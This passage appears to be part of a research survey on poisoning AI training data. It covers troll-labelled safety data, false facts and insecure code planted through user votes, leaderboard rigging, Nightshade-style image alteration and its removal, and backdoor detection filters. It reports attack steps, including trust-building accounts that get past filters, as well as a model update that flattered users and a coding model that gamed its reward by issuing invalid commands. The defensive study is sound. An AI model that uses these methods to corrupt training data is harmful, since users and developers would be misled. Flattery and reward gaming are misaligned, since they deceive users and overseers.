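|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Half ordinary trolls | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Half master trolls | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Half lazy trolls | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Half safe trolls | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
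| Half unsafe trolls | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Half gaslight trolls | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

### When the filter sides with the trolls

Against gaslight trolls, all four filters made the classifier less accurate. Its error rate was 21 percent without a filter, 31 percent with per-example removal, and between 28 and 38 percent with the three methods that take the user into account. A fifth method, which mixes each user's label with the model's own prediction during training instead of removing anything, left the error rate at 21 percent.

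The filters have no independent knowledge of which messages are unsafe. Their predictions come from models that trained on the same poisoned data. If the helpers' messages follow the proportions of the original collection, a training set contains roughly:

- 100 difficult unsafe messages from trolls, all marked safe
- 90 safe messages from helpers, marked safe
- 10 ordinary unsafe messages from helpers, marked unsafe

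When the developer holds out one part of this set, the rest still contains dozens of disguised insults marked safe and none marked unsafe. A model trained on the rest learns to label disguised insults safe, so its predictions match the trolls' labels in the held-out part. When a helper correctly marks an insult unsafe, the model's prediction may well differ, because such labels are a small minority.

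The detection figures fit this explanation. Per-example removal found only 12 percent of the gaslight trolls' messages, and 71 percent of the messages it removed came from helpers. With 100 messages from each group, it discarded about 12 from trolls and 29 from helpers, which raised the trolls' share of the remaining data from 50 to about 55 percent.

Checking the user's other messages does not correct this and can make it worse. If a gaslight troll sends ten messages and the model gives each label a probability of 0.95, every message raises the score of the other nine. A helper who sends nine safe messages and one unsafe one may have a lower average than the troll. The nearest-neighbour filter on email had a similar fault, because planted messages made one another look normal.

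Per-user removal had the highest error rate, 38 percent, even though it discarded 63 percent of the gaslight trolls' messages and none of the helpers'. Ju and colleagues do not explain this. The cause may be the 24 extra messages they used to choose settings and decide when to stop training, which could also carry wrong labels.

The researchers suspect that part of the general problem is that the training data contains no difficult unsafe messages with correct labels. If so, adding even a modest number of them from people the developer trusts should help, because the trolls' labels could then be checked against correct ones.

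### Using a model from outside the stream

Ju and colleagues also tried the soft score on 527 human messages from 81 real BlenderBot conversations. These users had not labelled their own messages, so the researchers treated every message as marked safe, as in the gaslight case. This time the soft score worked better than judging each message alone.

The researchers took their judgments from a safety classifier that others had trained earlier on separate data, so the users being examined had no influence on it. This is probably the important difference. The users were also real people misbehaving in ordinary ways, not trolls who had designed their messages to pass the filter.

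An outside classifier can also miss unsafe messages. BlenderBot's original safety classifier scored 51 out of 100 for detecting unsafe messages in the public conversations, on a measure that combines the share of unsafe messages it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. After researchers retrained it on labels from crowdworkers, it scored 98. The comparison somewhat understates the original's performance, because it had already screened those conversations as they took place, so any unsafe replies left in them were ones it had missed. Still, the result shows why a developer cannot keep using an old, clean classifier without updating it. It is safer to update it with labels from people the developer has chosen than with labels from the users whose messages it screens.

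### What the 2023 follow-up found

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) used the public data to build a successor, BlenderBot 3x. Their main analysis covered 227,637 conversations from August to November 2022. They classed a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5 percent of its messages. About a quarter of conversations met this threshold. Crowdworkers rated 55 percent of the human messages in these conversations as bad, compared with 25 percent in the others.

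Conversations were also adversarial far more often after the launch than among the small group of early users Meta had attracted through advertising. After press coverage, many more people wanted to discuss divisive politics, Facebook or Meta's chief executive. A distribution check that used the early conversations as its reference set could therefore have raised an alarm at launch even without an organised attack.

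When researchers added all human messages to the training data for a smaller version of BlenderBot, its share of good replies fell from 83 to 79 percent, as estimated by another model. This may be partly because people talking to a chatbot do not write the way a chatbot should reply.

The researchers got better results with a reward model, which predicts whether people would judge a reply good or bad. When the model was trained on users' votes, its predictions matched paid crowdworkers' judgments 80.7 percent of the time. Removing users whose votes too often contradicted the model's predictions raised this to 82.0 percent. Training the model on crowdworkers' judgments instead raised it to 88.8 percent, with about a quarter as many labels.

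For the full-sized BlenderBot 3x, the researchers used the reward model and the updated safety classifier to label BlenderBot's past replies as good or bad examples. They also discarded good examples from the conversations of users who had written unsafe messages. Crowdworkers rated 94.4 percent of the new model's replies as good, compared with 85.3 percent for the old one, and the share of inappropriate replies fell from 1.3 to 0.4 percent.

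Those ratings come from conversations whose earlier messages were safe, so they show that public data can improve a chatbot but not that the filter would stop a planned attack. The rule against users who write unsafe messages catches people who insult the bot, but it would miss someone who politely teaches it a falsehood. It also discards useful data, since 77 percent of BlenderBot's replies in adversarial conversations were good.

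### One person with many accounts

Every method that judges users assumes that the developer knows which messages come from the same person. SafetyMix included that information, but on a real service one person can open many accounts. Shuster and colleagues don't mention a login on the BlenderBot site, and requiring one would only slow down someone doing this.

If an adversary sends only one message from each account, the soft score has no other messages from that account to average. The developer then has to judge each message on its own, as in per-example removal, or distrust every new user.

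An attacker can also build up trust first. Suppose an account sends nine honest messages with an average score of 0.95, then one planted message that the model scores at only 0.1. With α = 0.5, the planted message gets a combined score of 0.525 and passes a threshold of 0.5. It would have failed if it came from an account without that history. The combined filter resists this better because it still removes any message whose label conflicts with the model's prediction, however trustworthy the user seems.

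Building trust this way takes nine honest messages for each planted one, but a language model can write them. *Optimus* (2025), which proposes a defence against toxic training conversations, describes an adversary who poses as normal users while a chatbot learns from recent chats. It cites earlier research in which a training set with 1 percent toxic conversations was enough to make a chatbot toxic.

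At 1 percent, an adversary would influence the filter's own model much less than the trolls who supplied half of SafetyMix's data did. But on a subject that honest users rarely mention, a few accounts can still supply most of the filter's training examples. Ju and colleagues did not test smaller groups of gaslight trolls or repeated retraining on new conversations. Mistakes that the filter lets through in one round of retraining could weaken it in the next, as chaff weakened the network monitor.

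Linking the same person's accounts would make some of these attacks much harder. In SafetyMix, each user supplies about ten messages, so a limit of ten messages per account would not affect the ten gaslight trolls. If the developer discovered that one person ran all ten accounts, the same limit would cut their contribution from 100 messages to ten, and the helpers' 100 messages would easily outweigh them.

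A developer can look for accounts that share an internet address, were opened at the same time or send similar text. None of these signs proves that one person is responsible. Students in a university residence may share an address and all open accounts the week their course begins, and people repeating the same online joke may send almost identical messages. If the developer wrongly treats 200 students as one user, a limit on each user's contribution discards most of what they wrote. An adversary who knows the signs can avoid them by using different addresses, opening accounts over several months and having a language model reword each message.

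## Upvotes and downvotes as training data

Users who vote on a chatbot's answers contribute judgements of the model's text rather than text of their own, so many developers have regarded votes as a low risk. But in 2025, researchers at MIT showed that votes from a single user could make small models favour false claims and insecure code. The same year, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the model flatter users. Training on users' votes probably contributed to the flattery.

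### From a vote to a change in the model

Developers use a vote as a comparison because it doesn't include a better answer. Each comparison, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, an answer that someone preferred and one that they rejected. If a chatbot shows two answers side by side, one click produces a pair. A thumbs-up applies to only one answer, so the developer has to find a second answer to pair it with or use a training method that accepts single votes.

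One common approach is to train a reward model first, as Meta's researchers did for BlenderBot 3x. It gives every answer a score r, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give 50 percent, and a one-point lead gives 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores to fit the votes. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the votes also affect answers that nobody has voted on.

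Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot on the pairs without a separate reward model. For each answer, the program calculates how much training has changed its probability:

s = ln(probability now / probability before training)

It then minimises

−ln σ(β × (s_preferred − s_rejected))

where β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Suppose two answers begin at 50 percent each and training moves them to 80 and 20. With β = 0.1, the loss falls only from 0.69 to 0.63, so training continues to push in the same direction. A related method, KTO, works with single upvotes and downvotes.

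In all of these methods, a user can choose both the question and how to rate the answer. If a model gives a certain false answer once in 100 attempts, a user who asks 1,000 times will see it about ten times and can upvote it each time. A well-chosen prompt can make the false answer much more common.

### Two hundred votes among two thousand

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Hypnosis* on Zephyr-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. They checked the results on another model of similar size. Their attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes the false one. After training on these votes, the model gives the false statement more often, even without that instruction.

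In the main experiments, the attacker supplied 200 of 2,000 votes, a poison rate of 10 percent. The researchers tried to plant facts about invented animals, false financial news such as a 9 percent one-day fall in the S&P 500, and code that skips a security check when it connects to a website. They then had the model choose between a planted answer and a sound one.

After the attack, the model chose planted answers about invented animals 51 percent of the time, up from 5 percent. The rate reached 65 percent if the attacker's prompts had included the question itself. For financial news, it rose from 34 to 80.7 percent. After the attack on code, the model chose the insecure version 53 percent of the time. Guessing between two options would give 50 percent, so the results of 51 and 53 percent suggest that the model had no clear preference for the attacker's version.

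The researchers also let the model write its own answers. It produced the insecure code in 60 percent of its solutions, but it did not repeat the invented facts or the false news, even when the attacker supplied up to 40 percent of 5,000 votes. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of 10,000 votes were planted, the planted content appeared in 16 percent of answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it can already do is easier than teaching it a new concept.

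In a comparison experiment, the attacker wrote the training examples directly. At the same size and poison rate, the model gave the planted answer to 93 percent of open questions. Restricting outsiders to votes therefore protected considerably against false facts, but much less against insecure code.

The attacks hardly affected the model's general ability. On TinyMMLU, a short test of knowledge in many subjects, it still scored around 60 percent after learning about the invented animals. Its score rose by about 2 percent after it learned the false financial news.

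### How realistic the mixture was

The attack's success depended mainly on the number of planted votes rather than their share of all votes. With 100 planted votes and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73 percent of the time. The researchers attribute this to the planted votes all pushing the model in one direction, while ordinary votes on other subjects do little to cancel them.

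The test is also less realistic for well-known subjects because the ordinary votes came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers, and not from people using the same chatbot. On a real service, many people ask about share prices, and some would downvote a report of a crash that never happened, while a claim about an invented animal would not attract such downvotes.

A script also simulated the attacker's votes by assembling the examples and labelling them. In separate tests, Zephyr wrote the requested false statement in 68 percent of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in 43 percent. A real attacker would therefore need about 300 attempts to get 200 false statements from Zephyr to upvote, which one person could manage.

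The training method matters more. These results come from KTO, which trains the model directly on votes. With DPO, the researchers report planted answers in 11 percent of choices and 5 percent of open answers, which they call comparable but which is far below the 65 percent they reached with KTO. Reward models may also be harder to poison. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers corrupted one, but only with an amount of poisoned data that may be impractical. Companies may also have safeguards that Hillel and colleagues could not test.

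### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had begun withdrawing it by 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. This was an early assessment, and the company did not say how much the votes had contributed. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

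The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. The company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, among other things, in such trials, so the trial partly measured the model by the same standard that had helped to make it flattering.

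This was not an attack, so a filter for dishonest voters would not have helped. Checking whether independent voters agreed might even have strengthened the case for release, because many honest people like flattery. OpenAI has promised to add tests for flattery and to block releases over concerns about a model's behaviour even when trial results look good.

### Dishonest voters on a leaderboard

Some of the best public evidence on detecting dishonest voters comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one, for a tie or against both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It uses the votes for a public ranking rather than for training, but calculates the ranking with essentially the same formula as a reward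 model.

Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, simulated attacks using 1.7 million real votes. They assumed that an attacker could recognise a chosen model's answers with 95 percent accuracy, as their own tests suggested. In the simulation, moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 votes. This was 0.2 percent of all votes, but nearly 7 percent of the votes already cast on that model. At the time, the leaderboard's operators knew of no real attempt to rig the ranking.

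The site can compare a visitor's votes with earlier votes on the same models. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, give the calculation for each vote:

p = (1 + past votes at least as favourable to the first model) / (1 + all past votes on the pair)

If the first model has won 10 of 100 contests against the second, a vote for it gives p = 11/101, or about 0.11. The program combines a visitor's results as

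M = −2 × Σ ln p

and flags the visitor if M is too large for the number of votes. It checks at five random points in the first 100 votes, which makes it harder for a dishonest visitor to plan around the checks.

At the stricter of the two tested settings, five of these surprising votes in a row give M = 22.2, just above the threshold of 21.2. If the visitor adds five unsurprising votes with p = 1, M stays the same but the threshold rises to 35, so the visitor passes. The formula also gives p = 1 for every vote for the second model, however surprising, so the operators would need a reversed version of the test as well.

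Chiang and colleagues tried the method on 25 visitors with repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 normal visitors. At the stricter setting, it flagged 13 of the first group and one of the second. The 12 it missed in the first group were not trying to evade it, as far as anyone knows. False alarms would also be a problem in practice, because dishonest voters are probably rare. If 100 of 10,000 visitors were dishonest, a test with these error rates would flag 52 of them along with 396 honest people. *SciArena* (2025), a voting platform for answers about scientific literature, uses the same approach.

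Huang and colleagues tested a similar method against planned attacks. It identified attackers who voted at random whenever their chosen model was absent, but those who followed the public ranking in those contests easily avoided detection. The site could catch them by publishing a slightly altered ranking and looking for visitors whose votes matched the alterations, but this would make the ranking less accurate. A company that collects votes on its own chatbot has an advantage because it doesn't have to publish how people vote.

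An attacker can also change a model's rank by voting on other models, because the formula connects all the scores. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) moved a model up about ten places this way with 20,000 simulated votes. When about 20 percent of the attacker's votes were normal, a test like Huang's detected only 20 percent of cases, and the attacker kept more than 85 percent of the gain in rank.

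Min and colleagues also tried two simpler defences. One temporarily suspended visitors who repeated the same choice 100 times. This removed 80 percent of the gain from an attacker who abstained whenever the model they were promoting was absent, but the attacker could get around it by voting at random instead of abstaining. The other, an outlier filter, discarded votes against strong favourites. When it discarded every vote against a model with more than a 70 percent chance of winning, the strongest attacks still gained six or seven places.

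That filter also distorts honest results. If one model wins 80 percent of its contests against another, the filter discards the other 20 percent of votes, and the favourite appears to win every time. People's standards also rise over time, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, so old votes may become a poor reference for judging new ones.

### Vote caps and independent agreement

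A limit on votes per account forces an attacker to obtain more accounts. Huang and colleagues calculate the total cost as

(number of accounts × cost per account) + (number of actions × cost per action) + preparation

Without any controls, the attacker's main expense is preparation, which they estimate at no more than $440. In their simulation, lifting the fifth-ranked model to first place took 206,000 conversations, because the site rarely offered the attacker the right model. With a limit of 100 conversations per account, the attacker would need 2,060 accounts.

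Caps offer less protection when users choose what to vote on. With a limit of ten votes per account, an attacker would need only 20 accounts to cast the 200 votes in the MIT experiment. Huang and colleagues suggest basing the cap on honest users' activity, for example the median, but a cap set there would restrict about half of those users.

Logins and bot checks make each account or vote harder to obtain, but neither is reliable on its own. In October 2024, Zhao, Rush and Goyal used a program to send 100 prompts to Chatbot Arena and cast a vote despite two bot checks (*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, 2024). Requiring a login can also change how honest people use a site, since they are no longer anonymous.

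A developer could instead train on an answer only after several independent people had approved it. The developer must choose those people, because if users decide what to vote on, an adversary can send several accounts to the same answer. If an adversary controls 1 percent of accounts and the developer picks three at random, the chance that the adversary controls all three is one in a million. The developer may not be free to show one user's private chat to others, so this check could require paid reviewers.

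Honest people also disagree. In Chatbot Arena's tests, ordinary voters agreed with experts in 73 to 83 percent of contests, and the experts agreed with each other in 79 to 90 percent. If each honest person approves a good answer 75 percent of the time, only 42 percent of good answers will get three approvals out of three. Requiring two out of three would keep 84 percent and give the adversary only about three chances in 10,000 of controlling the result. I think the majority rule is the better choice, but it can't correct errors that voters share. For example, all three may approve a plausible report about interest rates that none of them has checked.

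### Votes on answers the model rarely gives

The MIT attack relies on a prompt with extra instructions that make a false answer unusually likely. A developer could look for this by removing those instructions and calculating the probability of the upvoted answer given only the underlying question. If the answer is 50 percent likely with the instructions but almost impossible without them, someone should review the vote before training.

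Hillel and colleagues did not test this defence, but their results suggest that claims about invented animals should be easy to flag. Insecure code, which was the harm that appeared most often in open answers, would probably be harder to flag because models already write it sometimes. The check would also flag honest requests for fiction or role play. An upvoted answer may be rare because it is better than the model's usual one, and a developer can learn most from votes on such answers.

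Looking only for repeated prompts would be less effective. The researchers varied the wording of the attack, and it worked at least as well.

### Testing models that learn from live feedback

General tests would have missed the MIT attack because nobody would think to ask about an animal that doesn't exist. A developer could collect the questions whose answers were upvoted, ask both the old and the new model those questions, and have people examine the largest changes. If the rate of a false answer rose from 5 to 65 percent, this comparison would make it obvious.

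Frequent updates leave less time for such reviews. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its programming model, Composer, on users' responses. Daily Dose of DS dates the account to March 2026. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. It rewards the model based on what users do, such as whether they keep its edits, and tests each version for significant regressions before release. In a live comparison, edits remained in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

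Cursor also found that discarding data can create new problems. At first, it excluded examples in which the model issued an invalid command. The model learned to issue such commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures. In another case, the model learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, and Cursor noticed through monitoring that the model was editing less.

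Jackson and colleagues do not discuss dishonest users. They say training needs large batches because the feedback is noisy. Large batches should also limit any one person's influence on an update. But at one release every five hours, Cursor could release 33 versions in a week, and small influences could add up. Each new version therefore also needs a comparison with a much older one, as in the network monitors.

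## Altered images on the web: Nightshade and filters that use a network's features

Image generators learn from pictures and captions that developers collect from the web, often without asking the artists. Some artists now alter their pictures before posting them so that a model trained on scraped copies learns something false. This is data poisoning, but the artists may be the wronged party, and a developer's filter may be a way to take their work anyway.

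Anyone who posts a picture online can add to this training data. A crawler stores the picture with text from the page as its caption. The two best-known protection tools are Glaze and Nightshade, both from the University of Chicago. Glaze is meant to stop a model from learning an artist's style, while Nightshade is meant to damage what the model learns. Together they have been downloaded more than 8.8 million times, according to the website of LightShed, a later project that defeats both.

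### A hundred pictures for one concept

Older poisoning attacks typically needed to alter close to 20 percent of the training data, which is impractical when a model trains on billions of images. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) pointed out that usually only thousands of those images relate to any one concept. Suppose 5,000 images out of a billion show a certain breed of dog. A hundred altered images would be 0.00001 percent of the whole set but about 2 percent of the images that teach the model about that breed.

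Nightshade slightly changes the pixels of a picture of, for example, a dog, so that a neural network represents it much as it would represent something else, such as a cat. The picture still looks like a dog to people, so someone checking it against its unchanged caption, "dog", would see nothing wrong. A generator that trains on enough of these pairs starts to draw cats when users ask for dogs.

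About 100 altered pictures were enough to take over one concept in SDXL, an image generator from Stability AI. The damage also spread to related concepts, for example from "dog" to "puppy". Poisoning 250 concepts made SDXL worse at generating images in general, which would take 25,000 pictures at 100 per concept. The SDXL results come from further training of a finished model, so they are better evidence about updates to existing models than about models trained from scratch.

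Shan and colleagues also tried to filter out their own poison. One filter discarded pictures with unusually high training loss, and another discarded those that matched their captions poorly. With a false positive rate of 10 percent, such filtering found only about 47 percent of the altered pictures. In the dog breed example, it would discard 500 unaltered pictures and leave 53 altered ones, so the poison rate would fall from 2 to 1.2 percent. The artists could make up for the altered pictures it removed by posting about 90 more.

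In The Markup's *Meet Nightshade a Tool Empowering Artists to Fight Back Against AI* (2023), Shan said the team had made the poison hard to separate from good data so that companies would have a reason to work with artists. He also confirmed that Nightshade does not protect pictures that developers have already scraped.

### LightShed learns from the tool itself

Two years later, *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) detected Nightshade pictures far more reliably by training a model to recognise the alteration. Anyone can download Nightshade, so the researchers could produce as many altered pictures for training as they liked. In their tests, LightShed detected 99.98 percent of Nightshade pictures and wrongly flagged no clean ones. It also estimates the alteration in each picture and removes it.

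At that detection rate, five of 25,000 altered pictures would get past the detector. Artists would have to post about half a million to get 100 past it.

LightShed succeeds because it is trained to recognize one known kind of poison rather than to look for outliers. It is therefore unlikely to flag an unusual but unaltered painting, and it can detect poison that is neither rare nor extreme. However, someone has to know the kind of poison in advance. If the Nightshade team changed the alteration, LightShed might miss it until its developers had trained it on examples from the new version, but they could presumably download that version too.

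The developer also has the advantage of acting after the image has been altered. A picture posted in 2024 keeps its 2024 alteration in every copy that a crawler has saved, and a developer can design a detector for that alteration in 2026 and run it on those copies. This reverses the usual order, in which an adaptive adversary designs the poison to evade an existing filter. According to Nightshade's website, as quoted by The American Genius, the tool is "unlikely to stay future proof over long periods of time".

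Shan and colleagues argued in their 2023 paper that if a developer detects and discards the altered pictures, the alteration still works as a "do-not-train" filter because it keeps the artists' work out of the model. That argument holds for a tool that only detects altered pictures, but LightShed also gives the developer a usable copy. In the University of Cambridge's account of the work, Foerster warns that artists who use tools like Nightshade still risk having companies train on their pictures without consent.

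A developer who removes the alteration does so deliberately and can hardly claim not to have known that the artist objected. Foerster's team shares LightShed's code only on request and only for research, so a company would probably have to build its own version.

*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models can also remove protective alterations. In a user study, these models did better than LightShed against a protection tool called Mist. If they can remove alterations without examples from the tool that made them, keeping the next version of Nightshade secret would protect artists less than the LightShed result alone suggests.

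### Spectral signatures

Most developers who worry about poisoned data don't have a copy of the attacker's tool. To find backdoors of unknown form, researchers have tried looking for outliers inside a trained network instead of in the data itself. An image classifier processes a picture in layers, and the last layer before the answer usually produces a list of several hundred numbers, which are the picture's internal features. Pictures that the network treats alike have similar lists.

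Suppose an adversary adds photos of aeroplanes with a small yellow square in one corner and labels them "bird". The square changes few pixels, so it may hardly affect the scores of filters that use the raw input, like the five that Koh and colleagues tested. But a network that trains on these photos has to rely heavily on the square, because nothing else about them suggests a bird, so the square should have a large effect on the network's internal features.

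Tran, Li and Madry (2018) built a filter on this idea in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. The defender goes through the following steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take one class, such as "bird", and collect the internal features f(x) of every picture with that label.
3. Calculate the average μ of these features and subtract it from each picture's list.
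4. Find the top singular direction v, which is the direction in which the centred features vary most.
5. Score each picture by how far it lies from the average in that direction: score(x) = ((f(x) − μ) · v)²
6. Discard the pictures with the highest scores, repeat for the other classes, and train a new network on the rest.

Tran and colleagues discard 1.5 times as many pictures as they think the adversary could have planted. Their method resembles the spectral filtering used to estimate averages. It takes the opposite approach to the SVD filter on email, which treated the main directions as normal.

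To see when the method works, take a class of 5,000 pictures, 250 of them planted. Let the honest features have a variance of 1 in most directions and 4 in the direction where they vary most, perhaps from dark to bright backgrounds. If the planted pictures lie 10 units from the honest average, they add

0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75

to the variance in their own direction, which brings it to 5.75. That is now the largest, so the filter picks it. A planted picture typically scores about 90 and an honest one about 1. The defender discards 375 pictures, which include all 250 planted ones and 125 honest ones.

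With only 25 planted pictures at the same distance, the added variance is 0.5 and the total is 1.5. The filter then picks the direction from dark to bright, discards the 38 pictures with the most extreme backgrounds, and probably keeps all 25 planted ones.

Tran and colleagues proved that the planted and honest items separate in this way if the distance between their averages is at least

σ × √(6/ε)

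where ε is the poison rate within the class and σ² is a limit on the variance in any direction. At ε = 5 percent this distance is about 11σ, and at 0.5 percent it is about 35σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the first example works with less. It still shows that rarer poison has to stand out more for the method to be sure of finding it.

The defender also has to guess the poison rate. A defender who allows for 5 percent poison in every class discards 7.5 percent of the data, even if all of it is clean. The method also needs an extra training run and class labels, which text and captioned images from a web crawl do not have.

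### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues proposed activation clustering in the same year. It uses the same internal features, one class at a time. A program reduces each picture's list of features to a few numbers, then divides the class into the two groups that best fit the data. In a poisoned class, one group should consist mostly of clean pictures and the other of planted ones, because the network relies on different features to give them the same label.

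The program splits every class into two groups, whether or not the class is poisoned, so the defender has to decide which splits are suspicious. The defender can compare the groups' sizes, because a clean class often splits into groups of similar size, while a class with 10 percent poison should have one group with about 10 percent of the pictures. The defender can also train a new network without the suspicious group and then test it on that group. If the network classifies most of the group's "birds" as aeroplanes, the labels are probably wrong.

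A group's size is a poor guide to whether it is poisoned when clean classes contain minorities. If 10 percent of the bird photos show ostriches, the ostriches may well form the smaller group. Retraining would help here, as long as the new network could still recognise an ostrich as a bird without having seen one. A very small amount of poison causes the opposite problem, because the best division of the class may then be between flying and sitting birds, with the poisoned pictures spread over both groups.

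### Witches' Brew

Both methods need the planted pictures to share something unusual that the network picks up. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that works without this shared property. The attack makes a network misclassify one particular picture, for example an otter as a Labrador retriever. It uses no trigger, and every label in the training data is correct.

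Adding the otter picture with the label "Labrador" would have the same result, but a reviewer would notice it. Geiping and colleagues instead made slight changes to real photos of Labradors. Together, the altered photos move the network's parameters in nearly the same direction as the mislabelled otter would. The researchers altered 1 percent of CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, and the network misread the chosen picture in 90 percent of runs. Accuracy on other pictures changed by only about 0.1 percent, so ordinary testing would not reveal the attack.

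The test of an outlier filter used 2,000 altered pictures, all from a single class of 5,000, so 40 percent of that class was poisoned. The table gives averages over six runs.

| Pictures discarded | Planted ones among them | Expected with random removal | Poison rate in the class afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 248 | 200 | 38.9% |
| 1,000 | 467 | 400 | 38.3% |

The filter was a little better than chance, but it barely changed the proportion of altered pictures. Removing a few hundred of them probably doesn't stop the attack. In a separate test on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, Geiping and colleagues discarded half of the training data at random, and the attack still succeeded in all five runs. When they discarded 70 percent, it succeeded in three of five.

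The filter had little basis for telling altered pictures from clean ones because the internal features of both lay about equally far from the class average. A filter that examines gradients, as Sever does, might work better because the attack works through gradients, but Geiping and colleagues did not try one.

They did find that differentially private training helped. This method adds random noise during training so that a small group of items has less influence on the model. But getting the attack's success rate below 15 percent meant losing more than 20 percent of the network's ordinary accuracy.

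In the main ImageNet tests, the attackers altered only 0.1 percent of the data, but that was nearly every picture of a Labrador in the collection. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of roughly 1,300 pictures each, and the attack takes all its pictures from one class. Altering half as many pictures still worked in 80 percent of cases. One person posting holiday photos could not alter that much of a class, but the owner of a website that supplies most of the pictures on a narrow subject might be able to.

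Feature filters have done poorly on text as well. Eleven data-level defences, including spectral signatures and activation clustering, failed to stop Draganov and colleagues' poisoned instruction data, although most of the datasets contained only poisoned examples, so an outlier filter had no clean majority to compare them with. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested ten filter set-ups on fine-tuning data from a crowd of contributors. Five found none of the 100 planted examples, and the best overall found about 39 percent.

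### Can any filter tell a backdoor from a natural feature?

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj et al., 2023) argues that the underlying cause of these failures is that, without further assumptions, no method can tell a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. NIST's catalogue of attacks also mentions this problem.

Suppose many of the horse photos in a collection have the name of a picture archive in the corner, and no other photos do. A network trained on this collection may learn that the name means "horse", and it may then call a car a horse if someone pastes the name onto the photo. The archive may specialise in horses and print its name on everything, or an adversary may have added the name to create a trigger. Either would produce the same dataset.

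Because the files are the same in both cases, any detector that receives only the files must give the same answer in both, however sophisticated its algorithm. It will either wrongly flag the photos in the honest archive or miss the attack.

This is a strong argument against a universal detector, but it applies only to a defender who has nothing except the training set. A developer who also knows where each photo came from could discover that one new account uploaded all the marked horse photos in a single night. The argument also doesn't apply to LightShed, because its developers knew what the poison looked like.

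A developer may not need to know which explanation is true. A network that mistakes cars for horses because of some lettering has a fault, whoever caused it, and the developer can crop the corners or find other horse photos. That decision depends on the assumption about clean data that lettering doesn't make an animal a horse. People can easily supply such assumptions for horses, but doing so is much harder for a web crawl with millions of subjects, where nobody knows in advance which associations are wrong.

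The argument also concerns the worst case, so developers still have to test a particular filter to learn how often it misses the backdoors that people actually plant.

Khaddaj and colleagues then examined the assumptions behind existing defences. The spectral signatures method works if the planted items cause the largest variation in their class, and activation clustering works if the planted items form a group of their own. Khaddaj and colleagues' own detector assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Roughly, a feature is strong if each extra training example with that feature greatly improves the model's results on other examples with it.

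That assumption is sensible for many attacks, because an adversary with few planted items needs a trigger that the model learns quickly. The detector performed well in Khaddaj and colleagues' tests, but it has to estimate how training items affect one another. This takes many training runs and would be very expensive for a large image generator. The detector could also flag the honest archive's horse images, because a name in the corner is easier to learn than the shape of a horse. An adversary who knows about the assumption can choose a weaker trigger and accept that the backdoor will sometimes fail.

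## Comments, encyclopedia edits and planted pages in web-crawl training sets

Datasets of hundreds of millions of captioned pictures often contain only web addresses and captions. Developers download the pictures later, perhaps years after the list was compiled, and by then strangers may own some of the websites. Outsiders can plant text even more easily, since anyone can edit an encyclopedia, comment under an article or put up a page. But a crawler has to collect the planted text, extraction software has to keep it, and it has to pass several filters before it can affect a model.

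### Websites that change hands

If a website owner stops paying for a domain name, anyone can buy it and decide which pictures appear at the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, checked ten image datasets for lapsed domains. By spending $60 on these domains, they could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million pictures. A buyer can't change the dataset's captions but can choose domains whose pictures have captions that suit the attack.

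Even new datasets have this weakness. On the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1 percent of its images were on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000. The dataset had taken nearly a year to compile, and some owners had given up their sites in that time.

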